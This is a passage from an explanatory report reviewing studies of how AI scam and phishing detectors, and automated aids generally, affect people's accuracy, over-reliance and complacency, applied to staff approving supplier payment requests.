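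The results for the work-from-home scam are harder to interpret. About 97% of chatbot users classified it correctly, yet 89% said they agreed with the chatbot's answers about it. Those two figures are unlikely to occur together if the chatbot told them the email was legitimate. The chatbot answered each participant live, so it may have given some of them a different verdict from the one it gave the researchers beforehand. The scoring was also lenient, because participants could pick several labels for an email and only one had to be correct. The experiment shows that access to a chatbot doesn't automatically improve accuracy, but it is weak evidence about how a wrong verdict affects users.

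About 96% of people in both groups recognised a fake Netflix email, but the chatbot changed the reasons they gave. Of those without the chatbot, 90% mentioned the sender and 76% mentioned the link, compared with 45% and 32% of chatbot users. More chatbot users cited the email's content or its request for personal information. Nearly all chatbot users (138 of 140) had asked the chatbot to classify the emails.

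What people write down afterwards may not match what they looked at. The shift did no harm here, but it could with something like the fake ServiceNow invoices, if an approver discussed the content with a chatbot and never looked at the sender's address.

*Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) reports an experiment in which people also valued AI explanations that didn't make them more accurate. The 78 participants read eight chat conversations, four of them scams. One group also saw an AI model's verdict on each chat and the reasons for it. This group got 93.5% right, compared with 95.1% in the group without help, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who correctly identified a job scam were still more likely to call the AI's explanation helpful.

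Part of this may come from the question format. People in the AI group had to judge the chat and rate the help in a single answer, with options that combined "this is a scammer" with a statement that the AI's conclusion supported their suspicion. Someone who agreed with the AI could easily choose such an option without having learned anything from the AI.

The same participants benefited from another kind of help. In a separate experiment with eight chats, one group saw a score for how likely each chat was to be a scam, along with a prediction of what a scammer would write next. Accuracy was 95.2% in this group and 89.6% in the group without help. However, the researchers, not an AI, set the scores, knowing which chats were scams, and they based the predicted replies on what the other person really wrote next. Since no company can buy a perfect assistant, the result shows only what one might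 achieve.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found small improvements with a weak assistant. Each of 34 people judged three emails alone and three with a chatbot based on Llama 2, an old and fairly small model from Meta. They caught 91% of the phishing emails without the chatbot and 94% with it. When they called an email phishing, they were right 73% of the time without the chatbot and 77% with it. With so few emails, a handful of different answers could have produced both changes.

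### Why the experiments disagree

The table sets out the studies that reported overall accuracy.

| Study | Help | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Verdict and reasons | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| Stavrakas and colleagues | Raw indicators | about 51% | about 77% |
| Stavrakas and colleagues | Verdict and reasons | about 51% | about 98% |
| Tan and colleagues | Verdict and reasons | 95.1% | 93.5% |
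| Tan and colleagues | Perfect score and predicted replies | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| Morales Flores and colleagues | Chatbot | 72.5% | 70.8% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how well people did alone, since those who already did well had little room to improve. In the scam chats, almost all the benefit of the perfect scores came from one conversation, the job scam. Only 64% of unaided participants recognised it, compared with 95% of those who saw the scores, a gain of about 23 points after adjustment for age, education and other differences between the groups. On the other three scams, unaided participants were already between 94% and 97% correct, and the scores made almost no difference.

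This is mildly encouraging for approval workflows, because well-prepared requests to change bank details are hard to judge, which leaves staff plenty of room to improve. But these requests are hard for an assistant to judge too. The job scam was hard for people but easy for a scoring system that already had the answer, which no assistant has in the packaging case.

The accuracy of the help matters just as much. SmishX made no mistakes on its ten messages, and the chat scores were correct by design. GPT-3.5 had misjudged two of its four emails in advance. The Llama 2 chatbot gave a correct answer 79% of the time, a wrong one 9% of the time and no clear answer 12% of the time. These assistants were probably not equally useful. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so the poor results with those two probably understate what a current assistant could do against ordinary phishing.

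Clear verdicts also seem to help more than clues, although the evidence for this is less direct. The best comparison is between the two assisted groups in South Carolina, since both saw results from the same system. The Llama 2 chats also support this. Only about half of the chatbot's replies stated a definite position, and Tariq and colleagues estimated that the odds of participants following a reply were nearly five times as high when it did. In eight cases, people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, and in three they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

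An assistant that tells an approver that "some details may merit review" may have little effect even when it has found something important. Making the assistant sound more certain could make approvers more likely to act on its warnings, but would also make its mistakes more persuasive.

The design of the SmishX study may have slightly enlarged its effect. Participants answered, read the AI's explanation and were then asked what they believed "now". Some may have changed their answer because they felt the researchers expected it. The South Carolina team avoided that pressure by giving each group only one kind of help, and found a larger gain, so that pressure can't be the main explanation for the positive results.

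### What would be different for an approver at work

Participants in the SmishX study knew that the survey was about phishing, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more careful than they would be in real life. The other experiments also prompted people to consider fraud, by asking them to classify each message as fraudulent or genuine. By contrast, an approver opening the packaging invoice is thinking about whether the boxes arrived and when the bill is due.

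People are much worse at spotting phishing when they are just working through their email. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), participants processed a realistic inbox under a low or high workload. Between 30% and 88% of them fell for each of the four phishing emails. The most successful one appeared to come from a known sender, as the packaging email does. In the chatbot experiment, 96% of people recognised the fake Netflix email without help. The emails were different, so the comparison is rough, but some of the gap probably comes from whether people were looking for fraud.

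For an approver who isn't looking for fraud, it matters a lot whether the assistant gives warnings automatically. The chatbot in the spam experiment didn't, and participants used it because they were instructed to. At work, an approver would ask such a chatbot whether an invoice was fake only if they were already suspicious. An assistant that displays a warning on every doubtful request could reach people who would never have asked. Such warnings might even help them more than the assistants helped participants in these experiments, because unsuspecting people have more room to improve. None of the experiments tested this.

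The circumstances of a payment request also make fraud harder for the approver to catch. Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, studied how people responded to targeted phishing emails in their normal surroundings, without telling them in advance. Unsafe responses were associated with requests that matched what people expected and with a feeling of time pressure. The packaging email meets both conditions, because the company owes the money and payment is due. The SmishX researchers, by contrast, made participants wait 10 to 15 seconds while each explanation appeared on the screen, to make sure they paid attention. A busy accounts payable team would probably ask the vendor to remove that delay.

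Fraud is also far rarer at work than in these experiments, where usually about half of the messages were fraudulent. In the earlier example of 10 frauds among 1,000 requests, approvers as accurate as the SmishX participants with help would catch nearly all 10 frauds, but would also suspect about 114 honest suppliers. At the rates from South Carolina, they would suspect about 29. The assistant would still be a great improvement, because approvers as accurate as the SmishX participants without help would catch about 8 frauds and suspect about 400 honest suppliers.

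Those figures also assume that people stay equally alert when fraud is rare. Stavrakas and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an artificially high share of threats can make people look better at detection than they are, though their own study used a balanced set of emails. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when so few requests are fraudulent, because an approver who accepted all 1,000 without reading them would miss every fraud and still be right 99% of the time.

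The experiments also counted every suspicion about a genuine message as a mistake, but in an approval workflow that suspicion might usefully lead to a phone call to the supplier. Two thirds of the gain from SmishX came from persuading people that genuine messages were genuine. That helps someone sorting through text messages about deliveries. If an assistant reassured approvers as much about changes of bank details, they might make fewer unnecessary calls, but they might also skip a call that would have exposed a fraud.

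## What happens when the assistant's verdict is wrong?

A wrong verdict can leave people worse off than no verdict. In one small experiment, three quarters of the people who had recognised a phishing message changed their minds after reading an AI explanation that called it legitimate. Wrong accusations can also sway people, especially those who asked for the verdict. The experiments used text messages, emails, photographs of faces and statements about weekend plans. None involved a payment, so they are better evidence of how people treat bad advice in general than of how often it would mislead an approver.

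### When a fraud gets a clean verdict

The clearest case comes from a second study of SmishX, the text-message checker that greatly improved people's accuracy when its verdicts were right. Wang and colleagues gave 50 people the ten messages from the first study, plus a phishing message that SmishX wrongly labelled "legitimate". Before reading the explanation, 24 of the 50 had correctly judged that message to be phishing. After reading it, 18 of those 24 switched to the wrong answer.

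The other 26 had been wrong from the start, and the explanation supported their answer. If none of them changed their minds, the share of people who recognised the fraud fell from 48% to 12%.

Eighteen people who had spotted the fraud on their own gave up the right answer because of the advice. An assistant that merely failed to help would have left those 24 correct answers unchanged. In the packaging case, the 18 would be the approvers who were about to phone the supplier.

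The main result rests on only 24 people and one message. Even if that message were typical, the true share who switch could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 88%. The message also seems to have been unusually hard, since participants in the first study caught 83% of phishing messages without help. People who are unsure are presumably easier to sway, so a wrong verdict on an obvious scam might do less damage.

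In the first study, when SmishX correctly told people that a message they had taken for phishing was genuine, they rejected its verdict about 28% of the time. This estimate assumes that few people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In the second study, when SmishX wrongly told people that a phishing message was genuine, they rejected its verdict 25% of the time. The samples are small, but they show no sign that people pushed back harder when the assistant was wrong.

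Their reasons were similar too. Of the six who kept to their own judgement, two distrusted the wording, two distrusted a shortened link and one didn't know the service. Distrust of shortened links prevented a mistake here, although it had led people to reject correct advice in the first study.

### Mostly good advice with some errors

*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025), the 489-person survey mentioned earlier, had people judge emails with and without guidance. Some got generic tips, some got accurate advice about the particular email, and some got similar advice with the kind of occasional mistakes that real systems make. Advice about the particular email worked better than generic tips, but errors in it could make people less accurate.

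This advice described features of each email, so a company can't avoid the problem just by having its assistant point out details and leave the verdict to staff. If an assistant wrongly reports that a new bank account appears on earlier invoices, most approvers will conclude on their own that the account is legitimate.

Saka and colleagues also note that the phishing emails that get past filters are usually sophisticated and exploit differences between how people and computers read a message. The assistant's mistakes are therefore unlikely to be random. It will tend to miss fraudulent requests that look fine to software, and some of those will look fine to people too.

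*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) extended SmishX to follow whole conversations. The extended system detected 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 genuine conversations. One missed scam read like a chat between acquaintances and never reached a request for money, and the other ended soon after it began. All four false alarms were wrong-number conversations in which the stranger kept talking, as scammers often do.

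The researchers then wrote 76 innocent conversations that began the way scams do, such as a relative asking for money. The system wrongly flagged five of them, or 6.6%. That is still a good result, but many people would hesitate over these conversations too. If payment requests are similar, an approver who is supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes will mostly face cases that are hard for both of them.

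Users' trust may not reflect the risk of a wrong verdict. Adnan and colleagues found that people reported more trust in AI scam detection after using the system. In the first SmishX study, average trust rose from 3.5 to 4.3 on a five-point scale. Higher trust is reasonable after a run of correct verdicts, but it doesn't help users recognise the first wrong one.

### Who relies on bad guidance?

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell good guidance from bad. In the experiment, 295 people judged whether each of 80 photographs of faces showed a real person or an AI-generated one. Every face came with a prediction, and exactly half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants believed that the predictions came from AI and others that they came from people, but the researchers had made them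 all up.

On average, participants' answers matched the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right guidance from wrong.

The second figure overstates the harm, because people also make mistakes without any guidance. Pearson and colleagues took their baseline accuracy of 67% from earlier research. At that rate, someone who ignored the guidance would still match the wrong predictions on about 13 faces. By that estimate, wrong guidance caused about four extra errors in 40 answers, and right guidance prevented almost as many. Overall accuracy was 66%, not significantly different from the baseline.

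That baseline may be too low. The paper also reports that people in the earlier research judged the faces chosen for this experiment correctly 71% of the time on average. Compared with that figure, wrong guidance caused nearly six more wrong answers in 40, while right guidance prevented only about two, so the guidance did more harm than good.

In this task, people responded similarly to guidance whether they thought it came from AI or a person. Their answers matched wrong AI guidance on an average of 17.9 faces and wrong human guidance on 16.7, and neither overall agreement with the guidance nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

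How much people said they used the guidance mattered more.

| Reported use of the guidance | Matched right guidance (of 40) | Matched wrong guidance (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 29.6 | 20.1 | 62% |
| Sometimes | 30.8 | 17.1 | 67% |
| Not at all | 29.6 | 14.0 | 70% |

People who said they always used the guidance did no better than people who said they ignored it when its predictions were right, and much worse when they were wrong. This doesn't prove that relying on the guidance caused the difference, because people who found the faces difficult may have relied on it more.

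People who said they hadn't used the guidance (bottom row) were correct on 74% of faces when the guidance was right and 65% when it was wrong. Each face came with right guidance for some participants and wrong guidance for others, so the two figures should have been about equal if these people had ignored it. The guidance seems to have influenced them anyway. Approvers who read the assistant's verdict but sincerely believe they make up their own minds may also be influenced by it.

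People with more favourable attitudes to AI also did worse when they had AI guidance. Pearson and colleagues measured this with d′, which they describe as the ability to tell real faces from artificial ones. But they calculated it from how often people were correct with right guidance and how often they were incorrect with wrong guidance. Using the group averages, that gives

d′ = z(30.3/40) − z(17.3/40) = 0.70 + 0.17 ≈ 0.87

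which is close to the published average of 0.90. Calculated this way, d′ measures how well people separated right guidance from wrong guidance, which is actually the more useful question here. Among people with AI guidance, each extra point on a five-point scale of attitudes to AI went with a d′ about 0.19 lower. There was no such effect among people who thought that their guidance came from humans.

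The same issue affects another of the paper's findings. Pearson and colleagues report that participants leaned towards calling faces real, but that measure uses the same counts, so it seems to show that participants leaned towards agreeing with the guidance instead.

Wrong guidance had a much weaker effect here than in the second SmishX study, reversing perhaps 15% to 20% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, compared with 75% for the SmishX message. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. SmishX gave reasons as well as a verdict, it was right about the other ten messages, and participants used it to reconsider answers they had already given. A real assistant that is usually right and gives reasons is more like SmishX than like Pearson's cards.

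### When the assistant accuses an honest person

People are often reluctant to call someone a liar, and an AI verdict can change that. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each read a short statement about someone's weekend plans and decided whether it was true. They knew half of the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct answer, but they knew an accusation could cost the writer a bonus, even if the writer was honest.

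The researchers had trained a language model to detect the lies. It was right 67% of the time, while people without it were right 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. But while the model caught 81% of the lies, it also labeled 47% of the true statements as lies.

One group never saw the model's verdict, a second always saw it, and a third could pay five pence to see it. Each group had 510 people. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

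| Access to the verdict | Share who made an accusation | Liars accused (of 255) | Honest writers accused (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 40 | 58 |
| Shown to everyone | 30.4% | 94 | 61 |
| Available on request | 31.8% | 83 | 79 |

Showing everyone the verdict more than doubled the number of liars caught and barely changed the number of honest writers accused. People who had to request the verdict caught about twice as many liars as the group with no verdict, but they also accused 21 more honest writers. The difference in false accusations between the two groups with access to the verdict (61 and 79) could partly be chance. Still, those two groups made almost the same total number of accusations, and the accusations were less accurate when people had to ask for the verdict.

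Only 31% of the third group requested a verdict, but those who did usually followed it. They accused the writer of lying 85% of the time after a "lie" verdict and 6% of the time after a "true" verdict. When everyone saw the verdict automatically, only 40% accused the writer after a "lie" verdict.

Most of the jump to 85% probably came from receiving the verdict, rather than from suspicious people being more likely to ask for it. Von Schenk and colleagues let a fourth group request the verdict but never delivered it. In that group, people who asked made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant.

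The paper emphasizes that people who were automatically shown the verdict followed "true" verdicts 87% of the time but "lie" verdicts only 40% of the time. This comparison is correct but a little misleading, because 81% of people accepted the statement even without a verdict. A "true" verdict therefore changed few decisions, while a "lie" verdict roughly doubled the rate of accusations.

This suggests that an approver's response to a verdict depends on whether they asked for it. They may ignore a warning that appears automatically on a supplier's email. But if they choose to ask a chatbot "is this a scam?", they may accept its answer as final, even when it wrongly flags an honest supplier.

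Staff may start out more suspicious than these participants and less suspicious than the people in the SmishX studies. The nearest evidence on workplace email comes from *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), in which 30 people each judged 146 emails without help. They mistook 25.3% of the phishing emails for genuine ones and 11.2% of the genuine emails for phishing. If approvers also lean towards trusting emails, a wrong "genuine" verdict will often confirm what they already think, giving them little reason to question it.

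The lie detector was also far less accurate than the better phishing detectors, and lies were far more common in that study than fraud is among payment requests. If 10 of 1,000 requests were fraudulent, a tool with the same error rates would flag about 8 of them, along with about 466 of the 990 honest requests. A company would soon drop such a tool. A more accurate one would make far fewer false accusations, but staff would have better reason to believe those it did make.

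### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm wastes only a few minutes if the approver calls the packaging supplier and confirms that it has changed banks.

A mistaken flag from the assistant does more harm if the approver treats it as proof of fraud. Suppose the approver blocks the $48,000 payment and stops answering the supplier's emails. The supplier won't know why it hasn't received the money it is owed, and might hold back the next delivery or demand payment in advance. If the approver has also told colleagues that the supplier is a fraudster, someone will have to repair the relationship with the supplier. There don't seem to be good figures for how often this happens or what it costs.

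When the assistant wrongly flags an executive's request, the harm falls more on the member of staff. A clerk who holds up a real request from the chief executive because "the AI said it was fake" may get a sharp reply and be slower to question the next request. That would help criminals who pose as executives, because their fraud depends on staff being unwilling to question senior people.

Von Schenk and colleagues point out that a false accusation can hurt the accuser as well as the accused, and suggest that an algorithm lets people shift some of the responsibility away from themselves. This could be useful in a finance department, where a junior clerk may find it easier to query the chief executive's request if the software flagged it. But shifting responsibility also makes it easier to accuse a supplier without considering whether the evidence is good. Von Schenk and colleagues also name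 negotiations with suppliers and clients as a place where companies might adopt lie detection early, partly because people tolerate suspicion of outsiders more readily than suspicion of colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that higher stakes make people worse at judging when to believe the tool. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a 2021 laboratory experiment in which Chen, Zahedi and colleagues had 865 people use detectors for phishing websites. People's trust matched the detector's actual reliability more closely when the detector was more accurate, but less closely when the possible consequences were more severe. Phishing websites differ from invoices, but the result is a reason not to assume that approvers will use their best judgment on a $48,000 payment.

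False alarms also affect later requests. Adnan and colleagues warn that too many of them erode trust and make users tired of warnings. An approver who has called five honest suppliers because of the assistant's flags may not call to check a sixth flagged request that is fraudulent.

### Do explanations help people notice the error?

The evidence that people can spot a wrong verdict from the assistant's reasons is weak. The wrong SmishX verdict came with an explanation, and 18 of the 24 people who had first answered correctly still switched to the wrong answer. Those who kept their answer and gave a reason cited something in the message or their own unfamiliarity with the service. None of them reported finding a flaw in the explanation.

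But these experiments also don't show that the explanation persuaded people. In the lie-detection experiment, people who requested a verdict almost always followed it, even though it came with no reasons. To separate the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation, researchers would have to give some people a wrong verdict alone and others the same wrong verdict with an explanation, which none of these studies did.

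My best guess is that an explanation can expose a mistake only if it contains a claim the reader can check against something else.

If the assistant wrongly says "The new account matches the one on last year's invoices", the approver can open the invoices and see that the claim is false. If it says "The request is consistent with the supplier's usual tone", the approver has nothing to look up. That claim also sounds convincing in the packaging case, where the fraudster has copied the tone.

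Even a checkable claim helps only if someone checks it, and most people in the first SmishX study never opened the detailed report with the evidence. Checking was easier for participants in Pearson's experiment, who could compare the face with the prediction at a glance. But an approver who wants to check a statement about a bank account has to leave the assistant and open another system.

Wang and colleagues suggest wording the two kinds of verdict differently. The assistant would state plainly that a message is likely phishing and give its evidence. For a message that seems genuine, it would say only that it had not found enough evidence to decide, warn that it can make mistakes, and suggest a safe next step, such as going to the company's official website.

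For the packaging email, that would mean replacing "this request appears legitimate" with something like "no signs of fraud found in the email; the new bank account is unconfirmed". This is more accurate, and it leaves a suspicious approver with a reason to call. But the same cautious sentence would appear on nearly every honest request, and staff might soon stop reading it. Wang and colleagues did not test this wording, so it is unclear how many of the 18 people who switched would have kept their original answer.

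## Why do approvers check less when an assistant has checked first?

People tend to look for problems less carefully when they expect an automated aid to report them. In a flight-simulator experiment, students with such an aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. The equivalent in an approval workflow is a fraudulent request that the assistant doesn't flag. Unlike people in the second SmishX study, the approver has no wrong verdict to question, and may never think of calling the supplier. The evidence comes mostly from simulators, email tests and programming tools, and none of it comes from people approving payments.

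### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the simulator experiment, which Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick and published in a journal in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to follow a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone.

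Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the map and gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who then did nothing made an error of omission, missing a problem because the aid didn't report it. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students who obeyed it made an error of commission. So did people who followed SmishX's wrong verdict. An approver who skips a phone call because the assistant raised no flag makes an error of omission.

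The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The unaided students' score in the third row is calculated from their other scores.

| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

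The aid improved performance overall. It added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the events it got wrong. That is a net gain if every event matters equally. In accounts payable it could be a net loss, because the gains might be a few dozen invoices handled more smoothly, while one of the losses might be the $48,000 packaging payment.

The unaided students' near-perfect score in the second row slightly overstates how well they did, because on those six events the researchers counted any button press as noticing the problem, even if it was the wrong button. They scored both groups this way, so the scoring doesn't explain the difference between them.

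The students who used the aid guessed on average that it had announced only about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain why people check less either. They also reported putting in as much effort as the unaided group. An approver could therefore check less without noticing, even while sincerely saying that the assistant makes mistakes.

Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compare this to the way people make less effort when they share a task with others. They also suggest that people take mental shortcuts and treat computers as authorities. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

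The students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen. An approver has to open the supplier record or make a phone call, and so is more tempted to skip the check. But an approver has no joystick to operate and can usually put a request aside for an hour.

### Where the approver's attention goes

Psychologists call it complacency when people check an automated system less often than its reliability justifies. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained it mainly as a matter of attention. It appears mostly when people are doing several tasks at once, because they give less attention to the task a machine already covers and more to the tasks nobody else will do. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it.

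Suppose an approver has 40 invoices to clear before the end of the month. Six have no purchase order, and two suppliers are threatening to stop deliveries. Because the assistant checks for fraud, the approver works on the missing purchase orders. This is a sensible use of limited time, and it does harm only if the assistant misses a fraud.

The evidence that busy people fall for more phishing is weaker when no automated aid is involved. *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, the inbox experiment mentioned earlier, gave 115 people 15 minutes to deal with either 20 or 30 emails, four of them phishing. The busier group fell for an average of 2.60 phishing emails and the other group for 2.79, although the researchers had expected the busier group to do worse. Wrist sensors didn't show significantly more stress in the busier group, so the extra ten emails may not have been enough of a burden. People who looked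 at the sender's address were less likely to fall for phishing, and an approver who leaves the checking to an assistant may no longer look at it.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for errors of omission, because it suggests a single cause and leads organisations towards remedies, such as training, that don't address other causes. For example, an approver might read every line of the packaging email, find nothing wrong and approve the payment. The records would look the same as if the approver had read nothing because the assistant raised no flag. But telling this approver to rely less on the assistant wouldn't have helped, since the email contained nothing to find.

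### What is known about newer assistants

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that automation bias still occurs with newer AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. This is worrying for approval workflows, where staff can usually accept a request with one click but have to make a phone call to question it.

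Most of the newer research is about errors of commission. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) review work on language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* and note that researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared West Point cadets with the general public, shows why omissions are harder to study. The researchers defined automation bias as following incorrect advice and found rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. They could not measure omissions because every participant received a recommendation before having a chance to correct anything.

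To measure omissions, researchers need some cases where the assistant raises no alert and a comparison group without an assistant. None of the phishing experiments with language models described so far was set up to do this. The 1999 result is therefore still the best guide to what happens when an assistant misses a fraud, at least for assistants that flag requests automatically. It is a weaker guide to chatbots that give an opinion only when asked, because approvers don't wait for them to raise an alert.

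### Rare frauds are easier to miss

Fraud is rare in most approval workflows, and people are often worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2018, Sawyer and Hancock tested this by having each participant handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. According to Geeks.fyi's *Phishing psychology*, 1% of the emails had malicious attachments for some participants, and 5% or 20% did for others. Attacks were more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

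The experiment had only 33 participants, all students. Each participant in the 1% group received only three malicious emails. If the three groups were about equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks is based on roughly 33 malicious emails.

Later findings on this effect are mixed. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) found that people could become less able to tell phishing from genuine email when phishing was rare. But its participants were close to guessing in all three experiments, which left little room for rarity to lower their performance. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) used real emails, and more of them, with four groups seeing phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of phishing they missed or in how well they told phishing from genuine email.

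Rarity probably matters. The evidence from email alone is not strong, but it fits a broader pattern in security work. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer et al. studied people watching for cyberattacks and found that performance fell as attacks became rarer and as events came faster. An approver could face both conditions at the end of the month, when hundreds of genuine invoices arrive and perhaps no fraudulent ones.

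Lack of practice may be part of the reason. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people learned to review security alerts. Some trained on a set in which 52% of the alerts were real threats, and others on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more threats in training caught more of the threats in the new set and raised fewer false alarms.

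Even the 1% rate in these experiments would be high for many finance teams, and some approvers may work for years without seeing a fraudulent request. With a good assistant, they see even fewer. If it blocks the clumsy frauds before anyone sees them, the company is safer, but staff lose easy examples they might have learned from, and the frauds that reach them are the more convincing ones.

### One real flag in 41

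Suppose a company receives 100,000 requests in a year, 100 of them fraudulent. Its assistant catches 93.7% of the frauds and wrongly flags 3.8% of the genuine requests, the same rates GPT-4o-mini reached in Litvak's test when told to compare domains.

Frauds flagged: 100 × 0.937 ≈ 94

Genuine requests flagged: 99,900 × 0.038 ≈ 3,796

Share of flags that are real: 94 ÷ (94 + 3,796) ≈ 2.4%

The assistant raises about 3,890 flags, and about one in 41 is a real fraud. If each flag takes ten minutes to follow up, that is about 650 hours of work a year. An approver who works through the first 28 flags has about an even chance of finding no fraud. One who finds none has called 28 honest suppliers, annoyed some of them, and has good reason to think that the flags mean very little.

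In experiments cited in the intrusion detection paper, researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and the operators obeyed it about that often. An approver who did the same here would follow up roughly one flag in 41 and catch two or three of the 94 flagged frauds. This illustrates the danger but is not a forecast, because one in 41 is far below the rates anyone tested. The same paper cites evidence that operators who lack the information to check an alarm tend to either obey all alarms or ignore them all. A flag labelled only "suspicious request" would invite this.

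The paper's own experiment is more reassuring. Its 51 participants, mostly recruited through university computing courses and mailing lists, played junior security analysts. They reviewed alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time, and decided which alarms to pass to a senior colleague. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were.

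The group with more false alarms did not miss significantly more real threats. Its median participant caught 86% of them, compared with 83% in the other group, although its average was lower (69% compared with 78%). But the group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and only 33% of the alarms its median participant passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group. One participant in the group with more false alarms reported passing on many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

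Approvers will probably be less patient than the participants, who had no other work during the session, which lasted about an hour. Passing on a false alarm had no consequences for them. They also received no feedback, whereas an approver learns from almost every call that the supplier is honest. Even the worse of the two alarm systems was right about one time in seven, six times as often as the assistant in the example.

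A company can catch less fraud with an assistant than without one, even if approvers act on most of its flags. In the NEST-Phish study, people without help caught about 75% of phishing emails. If approvers stopped checking unflagged requests, they would have to act on about 80% of the flagged frauds to match that rate. This comparison slightly favors unaided checking, because the NEST-Phish participants would probably have done worse if phishing had been as rare as in this example.

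Approvers are harder to blame for trusting a missing flag, because on average it is good evidence that a request is genuine. The assistant leaves about 96,110 requests unflagged, of which about six are fraudulent. That is roughly one in 15,000, compared with one in 1,000 before the assistant checked. Calling the supplier about every unflagged request would take thousands of calls for each fraud found, which no manager would pay for.

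The reasoning fails when the requests differ from the ones on which the assistant did well. If the assistant can't tell the packaging email from an honest supplier's notice of a new bank account, it will flag the two equally often, and a missing flag won't change the chance of fraud. That chance may already have been much higher than one in 1,000, because a change of bank details is a riskier request than an ordinary invoice. But the approver sees the same blank space next to the packaging email as next to a routine bill for printer paper, and has learned from thousands of routine bills to treat a blank space as a sign that the request is fine.

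### Do expertise and accountability protect approvers?

Most of the people in these experiments had no expertise in the task and lost nothing if they made a mistake. Approvers know their suppliers and may have to explain a loss to their manager, so they might be more careful.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier experiments came from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. It found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, to online workers, who earn more by working quickly. All four studies without automation bias had experts doing tasks in their field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker signs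 of it.

In simulated flights described by Aviation Today, a cockpit warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots had been reminded beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine anyway, then stated in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. These were errors of commission, because the pilots acted on a false warning. Approvers almost never have to act within seconds, as a pilot who believes an engine is burning does, but these pilots knew the correct rule and still did not follow it.

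Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability makes pilots more careful. Telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful people may simply feel more accountable, so this second result doesn't show that feeling accountable causes better checking. Even if feeling accountable does improve checking, a company can't create that feeling just by adding a line to the approver's job description.

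Pilots in that study also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared. An approver might likewise remember matching the new account number to an old invoice when they had never opened one. Investigators who ask staff what they checked may therefore get honest but inaccurate answers.

Many companies require two approvals, but a second person may not add much protection. In an experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students flew the simulator alone and another 48 pairs flew it together, with both members responsible for watching the gauges. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the individuals. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a second approver has other work. In Baltimore, a second employee also approved the fraudulent change of bank account.

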